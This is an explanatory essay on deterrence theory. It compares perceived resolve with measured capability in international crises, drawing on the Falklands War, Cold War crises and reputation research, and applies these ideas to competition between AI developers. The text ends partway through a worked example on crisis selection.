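# Perceived resolve and measured capability in escalation and AI racing

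## Resolve, capability, credibility and racing defined

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep a rival from doing something, and many political scientists have studied when it works. Anyone facing a rival has to estimate both what the rival can do and what it is willing to do. Soldiers and scholars have long argued over which matters more. Napoleon said the moral outweighs the physical in war by three to one, and Paul von Hindenburg, chief of the German General Staff, predicted in 1916 that the side with the best nerves would win. *Resolve in International Politics* (Kertzer, 2016) includes both remarks. Companies and governments that build advanced AI now make the same two estimates. A developer decides how fast to move based partly on a rival's models and computing power, and partly on a guess about how much risk the rival will take to get ahead.

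### A war over islands and a race over chatbots

In April 1982 Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British colony in the South Atlantic that Argentina had claimed for generations. Britain sent a naval force, fought, and had retaken the islands by mid-June.

*Capability* is what an actor is able to do. For Britain in the 1982 Falklands War, that meant shipping an army about 8,000 miles and winning there. *Measured capability* is the part of this that an indicator records, such as a count of warships or a defence budget. *Resolve* is an actor's willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way, and *stakes* are how much the disputed issue is worth to it. Stakes contribute to resolve but do not fully determine it, because a government can care about islands and still refuse to lose ships over them.

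The junta knew that Britain had a navy but doubted that Britain would use it for a small colony. Its error therefore concerned *perceived resolve*, which is what a rival believes an actor's resolve to be. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain always ended up making a deal on colonial questions. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, would call this a *reputation*, a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies that observers draw from its past behaviour. They define a *reputation for resolve* as a reputation for being unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes, so Britain could look irresolute over colonies while still looking resolute over West Germany.

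*Credibility* is the degree to which others believe that an actor will carry out a threat or promise. It requires both capability and resolve, since nobody fears a threat that the speaker can't or wouldn't carry out. A threat usually comes with an *assurance*, a promise not to harm or exploit a rival that complies, and a rival that disbelieves the assurance has little reason to comply. *Escalating* means moving a crisis towards greater violence, as Britain did when its fleet sailed. *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation*, by the research firm NSI, uses the word in roughly this sense.

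*Racing* means developing a technology as fast as possible to beat a rival, even at the expense of safety. Its opposite, *pacing*, means deliberately limiting development to a speed that safety work can match. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is an example of racing. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but kept it from the general public. OpenAI, a far smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, and in the same week Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine.

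Google can't have learned much from ChatGPT about what a language model could do, since it already had one. It did learn that a competitor would release such a system to the public despite its faults. It also learned that the public badly wanted it, which showed how much was at stake. The case therefore fits the idea that willingness drives a race, but it doesn't separate the effect of willingness from the effect of a market suddenly appearing.

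Terms from military crises don't fit AI companies perfectly. Neither Google nor OpenAI was threatening the other, and resolve in a race is mostly a willingness to tolerate accidents, expense and criticism. But when a developer makes a *safety commitment*, a pledge to accept delay, expense or outside checks for the sake of safety, it is making a claim about what it will refuse to do to win. Competitors have to decide whether to believe that claim, as a government does with a threat. They will judge it partly by whether the developer has what Dafoe and colleagues call a signalling reputation, which is a reputation for doing what it said it would do.

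### What scholars mean by resolve

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), treat resolve almost as a number, the highest risk of war that an actor will accept before it gives way. Jonathan Mercer, quoted in a War on the Rocks essay, similarly describes it as "the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives." In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Robert Powell tried to give resolve and the related term "critical risk" firmer foundations. He modelled a crisis between states able to destroy each other as a series of bargaining moves under incomplete information.

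Kertzer defines resolve as steadfastness of purpose, something like willpower. It is how far an actor keeps to its aim when backing down becomes tempting, as distinct from what the actor wants. He argues that resolve is a state produced by an actor's stakes together with its traits, which are patience, attitude to risk, sense of honour and self-control. He rejects both the idea that resolve is a plain sum of costs and benefits and the idea that some actors are simply the resolute type. Dafoe and colleagues define resolve more by conduct, as standing firm in disputes of a given kind.

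The choice of definition affects what counts as a change in resolve. Suppose a state builds better missile defences. It would now lose less in a war, so the highest risk it will accept rises, and by Snyder and Diesing's measure it has become more resolved. Under Kertzer's definition only its capability has changed, because its purpose is no steadier than before. A finding that "resolve beats capability" is therefore hard to interpret unless the definition is stated.

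### Why perceived resolve and measured capability make an uneven pair

Resolve and capability each have an actual value and a perceived one, and indicators try to record the actual value with varying success. For Britain in 1982 the picture looks like this:

| | Actual value | What an indicator records | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Whether Britain could retake the islands | Ships, aircraft, budgets | Argentina's estimate of the force Britain could bring |
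| **Resolve** | Whether Britain would fight for them | No agreed indicator; past conduct, statements and fleet movements stand in | Argentina's expectation that Britain would settle |

Comparing perceived resolve with measured capability means comparing a belief with an indicator. Beliefs have an advantage in explaining decisions because people act on what they believe. A commander who has never heard of the enemy's new radar does not plan around it, even if a dataset records it accurately. If capability then seems to explain little, the reason may be that the indicator did not capture what the decision-makers thought they were facing.

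Resolve has a worse measurement problem, which can also make resolve seem to explain more than it does. Kertzer complains that scholars often infer resolve from the outcomes they want it to explain. For example, they reason that because the United States lost in Vietnam, it must have been less resolved than North Vietnam. Measured this way, resolve is consistent with any outcome, so no evidence could count against it. In 2019 slides that share the book's title, he reports the more useful result that resolve still matters when researchers measure it independently of the outcome.

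A fair test compares what leaders believed about a rival's capability with what they believed about its resolve. The concepts allow this comparison. Dafoe and colleagues note that a state can have a reputation for military capability as well as for resolve, and *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also treats both as subjects of reputation. Comparing actual capability with actual resolve is also legitimate, but it is more relevant to who wins a fight than to who chooses to start one.

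### The stand-firm rule

Decision theory shows how the two kinds of belief enter a choice in the game of Chicken. Each of two players most wants to hold firm while the other gives way, and a clash is the worst result for both. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, point out that rationality alone does not determine what a player should do, because holding firm risks disaster and cooperating risks exploitation. The choice therefore depends on what the player believes about the other. They trace much Cold War thinking on the subject to an elementary model by Daniel Ellsberg. He set out the logic of threats in a lecture of March 1959, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968).

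Let T be an actor's payoff if it stands firm and the rival yields, S its payoff from yielding, and P its payoff from a clash. Let q be the chance, in the actor's own estimate, that the rival stands firm. Standing firm brings T with probability 1 − q and P with probability q, so it pays when

(1 − q)T + qP > S, which rearranges to q < (T − S)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the highest risk of a clash that the actor will accept, which is very nearly Snyder and Diesing's definition of resolve.

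Suppose T = 10, S = 0 and P = −40, so the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. An actor that puts the chance q of a firm rival at 0.3 should yield, because standing firm has an expected payoff of −5. If greater capability makes a clash less harmful to the actor and raises P to −15, the threshold rises to 10/25, or 0.4. The unchanged estimate of 0.3 is now below the threshold, so the actor should stand firm, with an expected payoff of 2.5. The actor should also stand firm if P stays at −40 but q falls from 0.3 to 0.15, which gives the same expected payoff of 2.5.

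The two changes come out exactly equal, so the arithmetic is no reason to think resolve matters more. Their relative importance depends on how far each tends to move in practice and on where the actor started.

When a clash would be very bad, capability has almost no effect on the decision. With P at −1,000, a crude stand-in for nuclear war, the threshold is about 1 per cent. Halving the damage would be an enormous military achievement, but would raise the threshold only to about 2 per cent, which changes the decision only if q lies between those two values. This is why nuclear crises have long been seen as contests of will. Ellsberg's four techniques fit this view well, since they make a threat plausible without making the punishment heavier: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational.

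Yielding also brings losses, and these can change during a crisis, so even a credible threat may not make a rival back down. As the British fleet came south in 1982, Argentina had strong reason to raise its estimate of British resolve, yet it stayed on the islands. One plausible explanation is that withdrawal would by then have ruined a government that had staked its future on the invasion. In the example, if S drops from 0 to −25, the threshold rises to 0.7, and an actor that puts the chance of a firm rival at 0.6 will still stand firm.

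The rule is also simplified in a way that matters for AI. It gives the yielding actor the same payoff whatever the rival does, whereas the full game of Chicken has a fourth outcome, a compromise with value R in which both hold back. Racing then has the higher expected payoff when (1 − q)(T − R) > q(S − P). If T is larger than R, beating a careful rival is better than being careful together, so a rival's safety commitment, by lowering q, increases the incentive to race. If R is larger than T, the commitment creates no such incentive.

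In that second situation, perceived resolve can have the opposite effect. Let mutual care be worth 12, beating a careful rival 10, a race between both −15, and falling behind a racing rival −40. Racing becomes the better choice once q rises *above* about 0.07. The actor would much rather not race, but a slight suspicion that its rival will race is enough to make it do so. A rival that looks determined to race therefore provokes the actor into racing, whereas in Chicken it would deter the actor. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes a related danger between states. A highly resolved state may hide its resolve because showing it would probably lead the other side to prepare for conflict, even in cases where the other side would have complied to avoid war.

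### The argument for the primacy of perceived resolve

The case for giving perceived resolve the greater weight goes like this:

1. Capability is largely visible, so rivals have already allowed for it.
2. Willingness is private.
3. Decisions to escalate or race turn on what an actor expects its rival to do.
4. So news about resolve moves decisions more than news about capability does.

It is an attractive argument, and each step has a soft spot.

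Capability, like resolve, can be partly hidden from rivals. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and some bargain would leave both better off. Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their own capabilities and resolve, and have reason to misrepresent it to get a better deal. He argues that when rational leaders misjudge relative power, private information must be the cause. In AI, test scores describe the models that a developer has chosen to show, and its unreleased models may be well ahead of them, so rivals may not have fully allowed for its capability.

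The claim that willingness is private has better support. A state can't prove its resolve by announcing it, since an irresolute state would say the same, so it may turn to costly signals, acts that a bluffer would be unwilling to imitate. NSI notes that crises have often been most volatile in their early stages, when the adversaries are only beginning to learn about each other. But stakes are often visible, and a rival can guess without a signal that a country will defend its capital. Kertzer's account raises another difficulty. If resolve forms under pressure, a leader may not know in advance how much they will have, and a rival can't discover it because it isn't yet settled.

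The idea that decisions depend on what the rival is expected to do is close to the starting point of deterrence theory. Dafoe and colleagues describe conflict as often a "contest of expectations": if one country could convince another that it meant to stand firm, the other would back down. Not every confrontation works this way. Schram and Kenkel (2024) argue that Western governments that armed Ukraine were not playing Chicken with Russia. Arming Ukraine kept it in the fight and strained Russian politics, and Western leaders saw those benefits as enough to justify the background risk of a wider war. The stand-firm rule also covers the extreme case, in which yielding is worse than a clash. S is then below P, the threshold exceeds 1, and standing firm is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer convinced that second place is worse than a reckless race will therefore race against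 anyone, regardless of what it learns about its rival's intentions.

The conclusion also requires observers to learn about resolve and capability separately, but they often learn about both at once. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, which models a crisis between two nuclear states, takes up Thomas Schelling's point that a state's conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the risk of nuclear war. When a rival moves an armoured division to the border, it becomes more able to fight there, and most observers would conclude that it has also become more willing. Similarly, a developer that doubles its computing power reveals something about its intentions to its competitors. Whether to classify such news as a change in resolve or in capability is partly the analyst's choice.

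A factor can change a decision without being the most important influence on it. A country that can see it would lose badly may never start a dispute, so the recorded crises are a selected sample. This selection effect would make capability seem unimportant in those crises, even if it had largely determined which disputes became crises.

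## How rivals judge each other's resolve

To use the stand-firm rule, an actor needs an estimate of q, the chance that its rival will hold firm. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether leaders base this estimate on the rival's past behavior or on its current forces and its stake in the dispute. If leaders infer a rival's resolve mostly from its strength, some of the influence usually credited to perceived resolve is due to capability.

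### Past conduct or present circumstances

Harry Truman justified American intervention in Korea partly by arguing that doing nothing would invite aggression elsewhere. Schelling, whose work shaped early deterrence theory, made the more general claim that a state's commitments are interdependent, so a retreat in one dispute leads adversaries to doubt the state in the next. In the strongest version of this view, giving way over territory in Asia weakens a state in a dispute over who governs a country in Europe. Schwartz calls this "Hawkish Reputation Theory" in research described in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*. The Ford administration acted on this reasoning in 1975, when it responded aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of the American container ship Mayaguez, in part to show that the United States still had resolve after Vietnam.

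Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) point out in *Revisiting Reputation* that the theory spread because its logic was clear and it gave leaders firm advice. Few people had tested it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that deterrence theory does not require the lessons of an old dispute to outweigh the circumstances of the current one.

Daryl Press's doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), tests Schelling's view against a "power/interests" hypothesis, which holds that a threat is credible when it serves an important interest and the state has the power to carry it out. Press read American and British archival records of the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962 to see what leaders discussed. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down. If reputation worked as Schelling thought, Western officials should have come to treat Soviet threats as bluster.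 Press found that Soviet credibility grew over the period, as the power/interests hypothesis predicts.

In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press argues that German leaders in the 1930s paid little attention to whether Britain and France had kept their past commitments. On his account, they believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. This contradicts the familiar lesson of appeasement, that Britain and France taught Hitler to ignore their threats by giving way to him.

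Credibility includes the ability to carry out a threat, so some of this evidence isn't about resolve. When a German general dismissed a French threat because he thought the French army couldn't carry it out, he was judging capability. The Berlin evidence is harder to discount on these grounds, because hardly anyone doubted that Soviet troops could take West Berlin. The question was whether Moscow would risk the war that might follow.

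Press also found that American and British decision-makers worried constantly about their own reputations but did not use the Soviet record to predict Soviet behaviour. Snyder and Diesing had similarly found in the 1970s "massive evidence" that leaders think others judge them on past conduct, but little evidence that leaders judge others that way. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions from American policy in the developing world about how Washington would behave in Europe or East Asia.

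Mercer argues that observers tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. A reputation forms only when they attribute conduct to character. An adversary's retreat is welcome, so they explain it by circumstances, such as a temporary military disadvantage or trouble at home. An adversary's refusal to back down is unwelcome, so they attribute it to character. On this account, a state can earn a reputation for firmness among its enemies but can hardly earn one for weakness. A government that fights only to avoid looking weak would therefore gain very little for the lives lost.

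### What happens to countries that back down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics missed some of the effects of reputation. When a country backs down, observers learn that it cares little about the issue or expects fighting to hurt it badly. Years later they may remember only that the country has little interest there and forget the episode they learned it from. Their view of the country's interests, which Press treats as a rival explanation, would then already reflect its past conduct. Press accepts in principle that using an adversary's history to assess its interests would count as an effect of reputation, but he looked mainly for leaders who cited past crises as reasons for their predictions.

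A rival's past behavior can also influence leaders without appearing in the records of a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, leaders concentrate on what is new, such as troop movements and the other side's latest offer. They have known the old facts for years and allowed for them. Argentina's foreign minister drew his lessons from Suez and Rhodesia before the invasion of the Falklands, so a historian who read only the papers from the weeks after the invasion would find no direct sign that Britain's record had mattered.

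A reply to the sceptics in War on the Rocks says that appeals to reputation are sometimes rhetoric, but that American leaders in Vietnam and Soviet leaders in Afghanistan were clearly sincere, which would be puzzling if reputation didn't matter. This is weaker evidence, because leaders can sincerely believe something false, especially if they never see what would have happened if they had withdrawn.

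Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistical test is more informative. Their dataset covers 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats and displays of force as well as fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether one started a dispute with the other. A country acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes such as stalemates, because observers could interpret those either way. The reputation score started at 1 in the year after the event and fell by 0.1 a year to zero. They also controlled for relative power, distance, alliances and type of government.

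| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than two and a half times as likely |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country gets into | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it had yielded to | About 60 per cent more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than fifteen times as likely |
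| No victory by force in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent more likely |

The second row adjusts for the fact that some countries are always in disputes, and so both yield more often and face more challenges. This adjustment shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. The effect also remains when the researchers compare each pair of countries only with itself in other years.

The third row shows that countries that had only watched a dispute also became more likely to issue a challenge, which suggests that the winner isn't the only one to learn from it. But yielding affected later challenges less broadly than Schelling supposed. Yielding over territory had a very large effect on later territorial challenges, while yielding over something else had a far smaller one that fell just short of statistical significance. The fifteenfold figure is also relative to a low base rate,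 because most pairs of countries have no territorial dispute in any given year.

These results contradict the claim that backing down doesn't harm a state later, but they don't show that reputation is the main cause of disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that reputation has a smaller effect than many of the traditional variables of power politics. Its effect is slightly larger than that of changing a pair of states with one full autocracy into a pair of full democracies. The effect of geographic closeness was too large to show on the same graph.

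The test also cannot fully separate resolve from capability. A country that yields may be weaker than its official figures suggest, and its neighbours may have noticed. The researchers say that a military victory could create a reputation for strength or for resolve. Earlier statistical work produced more mixed results. Paul Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent, but they often found that states that had bullied fared worse too. Joseph Grieco found that countries defeated in a past crisis were less likely to face a new challenge from the same opponent.

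Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a sceptic writing in War on the Rocks, examined American threats meant to make other states change course. She concluded that the record does not support intervening in one country to coerce another. Her conclusion and the 60 per cent figure can both be right, because she studied whether threats succeed, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether anyone starts a dispute in the first place. Clare and Danilovic take a middle position in *Reputation for resolve, interests, and conflict* (2012), arguing that a state's record and its current interests together shape how it behaves in a crisis.

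### Reputations of countries and of leaders

If past conduct matters, it also matters whether observers attribute it to the country or to its leader. A government that could erase a bad reputation by changing its leader would have much less reason to fight for a good one. Robert Jervis raised the question in 1982, and for decades most scholars assumed an answer. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) reviewed 42 prominent works and found that 69 per cent attached reputation to the country and 21 per cent to the leader.

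Their own theory is that reputation should attach to whoever has the most influence over the decision. Observers want accurate predictions. If one person decides everything, that person's record is the best guide, and if a party or a parliament constrains the leader, the country's record tells them more. They define the reputational effect as

θ = P(stands firm now | stood firm before) − P(stands firm now | backed down before),

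where the bar means "given that". If θ is zero, past conduct tells observers nothing.

Two survey experiments tested how much a reputation for resolve belongs to a country and how much to its leader. One described unnamed countries A and B, and the other described a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran, based on a think tank's war game. Some respondents read that a past crisis had happened under the current leader, and others that it had happened under a predecessor. Any effect that remains after a change of leader must belong to the country, and any additional effect when the leader is the same belongs to the leader. Respondents drew large inferences from past behavior even when the leader had changed, and having the same leader added about half as much again. For example, if a predecessor's firmness raised the expected chance of firmness by 20 points, the current leader's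 would raise it by about 30. The leader's share grew when respondents read that the leader had more influence over foreign policy.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no detectable difference between leaders who had backed down themselves and leaders who had inherited a predecessor's retreat. The two results are reasonably consistent, because if most of a reputation belongs to the country, the leader's smaller share could easily go undetected in two centuries of noisy data. A new government can therefore expect to inherit much of its predecessor's reputation.

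Observers may also learn about a leader's resolve from conduct unrelated to foreign policy. In August 1981 Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. His national security adviser, Richard Allen, called it "Reagan's first foreign policy decision", and an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) expect observers to draw such lessons only when the costs of the domestic choice resemble those of war and the choice matters a lot to the leader compared with foreign policy.

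The second condition matters because a leader who expects more crises may fight in this one just to look tough. Observers know that, so they discount what they see. A ruler facing a mass uprising is too busy trying to survive to worry about what foreign governments will conclude, which makes the ruler's conduct more revealing. In their main experiment, Goldfien and colleagues found that violently suppressing protests raised a leader's perceived resolve as much as fighting in an earlier international crisis did. Staging a coup and bargaining hard over health care reform also raised it. A supplementary experiment again found domestic effects, but no single domestic choice had as large an effect as an international crisis. The evidence that domestic conduct affects perceived resolve is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters as much as international conduct.

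### Capability as evidence of resolve

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) uses a conjoint experiment to show how observers weigh past conduct against other features of a country, which an experiment that varies only past conduct can't do. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher writes short profiles with several features and draws the value of each feature at random. One profile might describe a country with a strong army, little at stake and a record of backing down. Because the features vary independently, the other features balance out when the researcher compares profiles with strong armies to profiles with weak ones. The difference in average judgements of resolve between the two groups is therefore the effect of army strength.

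Kertzer and colleagues had about 2,000 American adults judge disputes between two unnamed countries. Capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions all substantially affected how resolved a country looked. The signals included ones that tie a leader's hands and ones that sink costs in advance. The researchers call their respondents "intuitive deterrence theorists" because they combined much the same cues that academic theories identify. These results count against tracing perceived resolve to a single source. Press was right that observers consider power and interests, but these respondents also considered past actions when told about them.

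Ranking the four effects by size would be of limited use, because each effect's size depends on how far apart the researchers set the values. Comparing a tiny army with a huge one will produce a bigger effect than comparing two mid-sized armies, however much weight people give to military strength. The robust finding is that capability changed perceived resolve even though stakes, signals and past conduct varied independently of it.

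The stand-firm rule shows why that inference is reasonable. Suppose A gets 10 if it stands firm and B yields, 0 if A yields, and −c if they clash. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B will stand firm. A does better by standing firm when 0.7 × 10 > 0.3c, or when c is below about 23. B doesn't know how much a clash would hurt A. If B thinks every value of c from 10 to 50 is equally likely, it will put the chance that A stands firm at about 0.33.

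Now A builds up its forces, and B concludes that c must lie between 5 and 35. B's estimate of the chance that A stands firm rises to about 0.61. If B's own threshold is 0.4, B should have stood firm before the build-up and should yield after it. A is no more determined than before, but B has good reason to think A is more likely to stand firm. The build-up probably also makes a clash worse for B, which lowers B's threshold. So A's capability affects B's decision by changing both how much a clash would hurt B and how likely B thinks A is to stand firm.

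Perceived resolve and capability are not independent causes, because capability affects how resolved a state appears. Estimating the effect of capability while holding perceived resolve fixed leaves out this indirect influence, and so underestimates capability. An analyst who ignores capability altogether will overestimate perceived resolve by crediting it with effects of military strength. This makes it harder to tell from past crises which of the two better predicts who wins.

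Kertzer and colleagues also found that respondents saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. Some theorists had predicted the reverse, reasoning that rivals should take a democracy's threats more seriously because voters punish leaders who bluff. Even if voters do punish bluffing, this does little to make threats credible to rivals who don't see it as a sign of resolve.

### Feelings about the country being judged

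Experiments with unnamed countries leave out the prior opinions that observers in real crises always have about the country they are judging. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review by Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021), singles out the psychology of the perceiver as a weakness in recent research.

Foreign observers drew opposite conclusions about China's resolve from its response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. China had warned of dire consequences if Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, went. After she left, its forces encircled the island, fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and simulated a blockade. Many observers concluded that Beijing was ready to use force over Taiwan, while others thought it had been bluffing, since Pelosi had come and gone unharmed.

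Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, examined how such judgements vary with people's opinions of China. They surveyed 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries between April and September 2022. Each respondent read about an accidental clash between their own country and China in a disputed area. In most versions two government ships collided, and several people on both sides died. A Chinese army unit demanded to arrest the other side's commander, and Chinese officials privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. Respondents then gave separate estimates, from 0 to 100 per cent, of how likely China was to use force even at the risk of war, to impose serious economic punishment, and to back down eventually.

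On average, respondents put the chance of force at 64.2 per cent, of economic punishment at 64.4 per cent and of China backing down at 47.4 per cent. Indians were the most sceptical of Chinese resolve, putting the chance of force at 57.9 per cent and of China backing down at 58.8 per cent. New Zealanders gave the highest estimate for force, 69.0 per cent.

People who thought China more powerful also thought it more resolved. For each step up a seven-point scale of perceived power, the matching estimate of resolve rose by roughly 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, or about 8 to 11 points across the whole scale. Respondents who considered China militarily strong put the chance of force at 65.5 per cent, almost six points higher than other respondents did. The gap for economic power was similar.

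Feelings towards China mattered about as much. People with colder feelings gave higher estimates of its resolve. Before running the analysis, Chubb and colleagues could see arguments in both directions, because people who dislike China might regard it as reckless and unbending, or as a bully that would fold when someone stood up to it.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether dislike of China leads people to expect it to use force, because someone who expects China to open fire on their country's ships also has good reason to dislike it. If dislike does drive the judgement, a government that stages a show of force will most easily convince its critics. They may already oppose any compromise with it, and the display gives them another reason to.

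As a rough check, the country averages don't support the reputational view very well. China has often punished other countries economically in recent years and has fought no major war for decades. If people simply extrapolated from that record, they should have rated economic punishment as much more likely than force, but they rated the two almost equally. Respondents in Vietnam, India and the Philippines, which the researchers classed as past targets of Chinese force, rated force at about 63 per cent on average, against nearly 65 per cent in the other eight countries.

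The four American treaty allies averaged about 65 per cent, slightly more than the other countries, even though their alliances should have lowered the estimates by making a war far more dangerous for China. These raw averages are weak evidence because they come from only 11 countries, which differ in many other ways. But they fit the idea that beliefs about a rival's power matter more than the military balance.

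Chubb and colleagues also had good reason to ask about force, economic punishment and backing down separately. In 2012 China and the Philippines faced off over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed atoll in the South China Sea. China kept its navy conspicuously out of the way, but it stepped up economic and political pressure, refused to leave and had control of the shoal after three months. An observer who asked only whether China was willing to use force would have underestimated its determination to win.

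### Beliefs about beliefs

In a crisis, each side judges the other's resolve and also wonders what the other thinks of it. Researchers call a belief about the rival a first-order belief, and a belief about someone's beliefs a higher-order belief. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that studies of reputation have concentrated almost entirely on the first-order kind. For example, B sees A stand firm and thinks A is tougher. But if A knows that B has noticed, A will expect B to be more careful, which makes standing firm safer for A. B can work this out too, which gives it further reason to give way.

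The earlier example shows how strong this effect can be. Before the build-up, B thought c lay somewhere between 10 and 50 and put the chance of A standing firm at 0.33. Suppose B learns nothing new about c, but A comes to believe that B sees it as tough, and so lowers its estimate of the chance that B will stand firm from 0.3 to 0.2. A now does better by standing firm whenever c is below 40. If B realises what A is thinking, B will raise its estimate of the chance that A will stand firm from 0.33 to 0.75. The highest risk A would accept hasn't changed, but A now thinks the risk it is running is smaller.

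Dafoe and colleagues estimated, in a survey experiment on what they call quasi-elites, that higher-order beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the reputational effect. If a record of standing firm made a country look 20 percentage points more likely to stand firm again, 8 to 14 of those points would come from reasoning about what each side thinks the other believes. The range is wide and comes from one experimental setting, but even 40 per cent would mean that research confined to what one side thinks of the other's character misses a large part of how reputation works.

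A reputation can fail for reasons unrelated to the actor's real intentions. In the usual story about the game of Chicken, a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if the other driver wrongly believes there is a spare wheel under the seat, the two will crash, because the first driver can't swerve and the second sees no need to.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew roughly what missiles he had, but he made a similar mistake in judging what the Americans believed about them. He had deliberately exaggerated Soviet missile strength, and American alarm about a "missile gap" convinced him that the trick had worked. He raised tensions over Berlin on the assumption that American officials thought their country was behind. They didn't, and they let him know by leaking intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated.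 Khrushchev then backed down. Neither measured capability nor his view of American resolve would, on its own, have been a good guide to his decision to escalate.

Jervis asked whether both sides in a dispute can have a reputation for high resolve at once, or whether one side's gain must be the other's loss. The answer may depend on higher-order beliefs, because two governments can each believe that the other sees it as the tougher party. This is dangerous because each then holds out, expecting the other to give way.

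### From survey respondents to leaders

Much of this evidence comes from people who have never had to decide whether to risk a war. In the best direct comparison, Kertzer and colleagues set their American results beside those of a related test on members of the Israeli parliament. The politicians interpreted costly signals in much the same way as the American public did, and also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. This is reassuring, because many of them had far more experience of security decisions than the average respondent. But since the agreement concerns signals and types of government, it gives less support to assuming that politicians and the public would weigh military strength or past retreats in the same way.

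The Israeli politicians also disagreed among themselves. In work on Israeli elites, the same three researchers found that the effect of a costly signal depended partly on the recipient's views on using military force. The American respondents had varied much less, and neither their education nor their foreign policy views clearly affected which cues moved them. A public average may therefore be a decent guide to what a typical leader will conclude, but not to what a particular hawkish prime minister will.

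Renshon and colleagues think surveys may even understate the effect of reputation on leaders. Their theory assumes that observers draw the most accurate inferences they can, and if leaders do this more carefully when the stakes are high, they should use past conduct more than the public does. Press's archival evidence suggests the opposite, since the officials he studied did not reason from the Soviet record even with nuclear war at stake. The difference in method probably explains part of this disagreement. A survey respondent reads in a single paragraph that a country backed down last time, without any explanation, while a cabinet has intelligence reports, diplomats' impressions and many reasons why last time was different.

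Leaders also rarely make these judgements alone. Wayne and colleagues found in 2025 that groups tended to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did. Nearly all the experiments described here questioned people one at a time, so they may understate how determined a rival looks to the groups that decide how to respond.

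## Whether power or resolve better predicts crisis outcomes

Political scientists have tried several times to find out whether power or resolve matters more by collecting past crises, recording which side was stronger and which cared more, and counting how often each got its way. Their results conflict. Much of the difficulty is that governments consider a rival's strength and determination when they choose which crises to enter.

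### Why crises are not a random sample

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as four decisions. A challenger decides whether to threaten a defender. If it does, the defender decides whether to respond with a threat of its own, for example by mobilising troops. The challenger then either acts on its threat or backs off, and if it acts, the defender either fights or gives way. Neither side knows how willing the other is to go to war. A leader who makes a public show of force and then backs down loses support at home, so bluffing is risky.

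Political scientists say general deterrence has worked if the challenger never makes a threat, and immediate deterrence has worked if the challenger makes a threat but drops it when the defender responds. A dataset of crises can only show immediate deterrence working, because no crisis occurs when general deterrence works.

To see how this distorts the evidence, suppose 100 governments each want a territory that a defender protects. Eighty are opportunists with low resolve and 20 are highly resolved. Taking the territory unopposed is worth 10 to any of them. An opportunist that meets a counterthreat backs down and loses 5. A resolved challenger presses on and, on average, ends up 1 better off than if it had done nothing.

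Suppose the defender's interest in the territory is doubtful, and challengers put the chance of a counterthreat at 0.3. An opportunist expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 from making a threat, so all 100 governments make one. Now suppose an alliance makes the defender's interest obvious, and the chance of a counterthreat is 0.8. An opportunist expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 and should stay out. A resolved challenger expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and still threatens. To be more realistic, suppose ten opportunists misread the situation and threaten anyway.

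| | Defender's interest doubtful | Defender's interest obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that make a threat | 100 | 30 |
| Counterthreats the defender issues | 30 | 24 |
| Counterthreats that succeed | 24 (80 per cent) | 8 (33 per cent) |
| Governments that go ahead | 76 | 22 |

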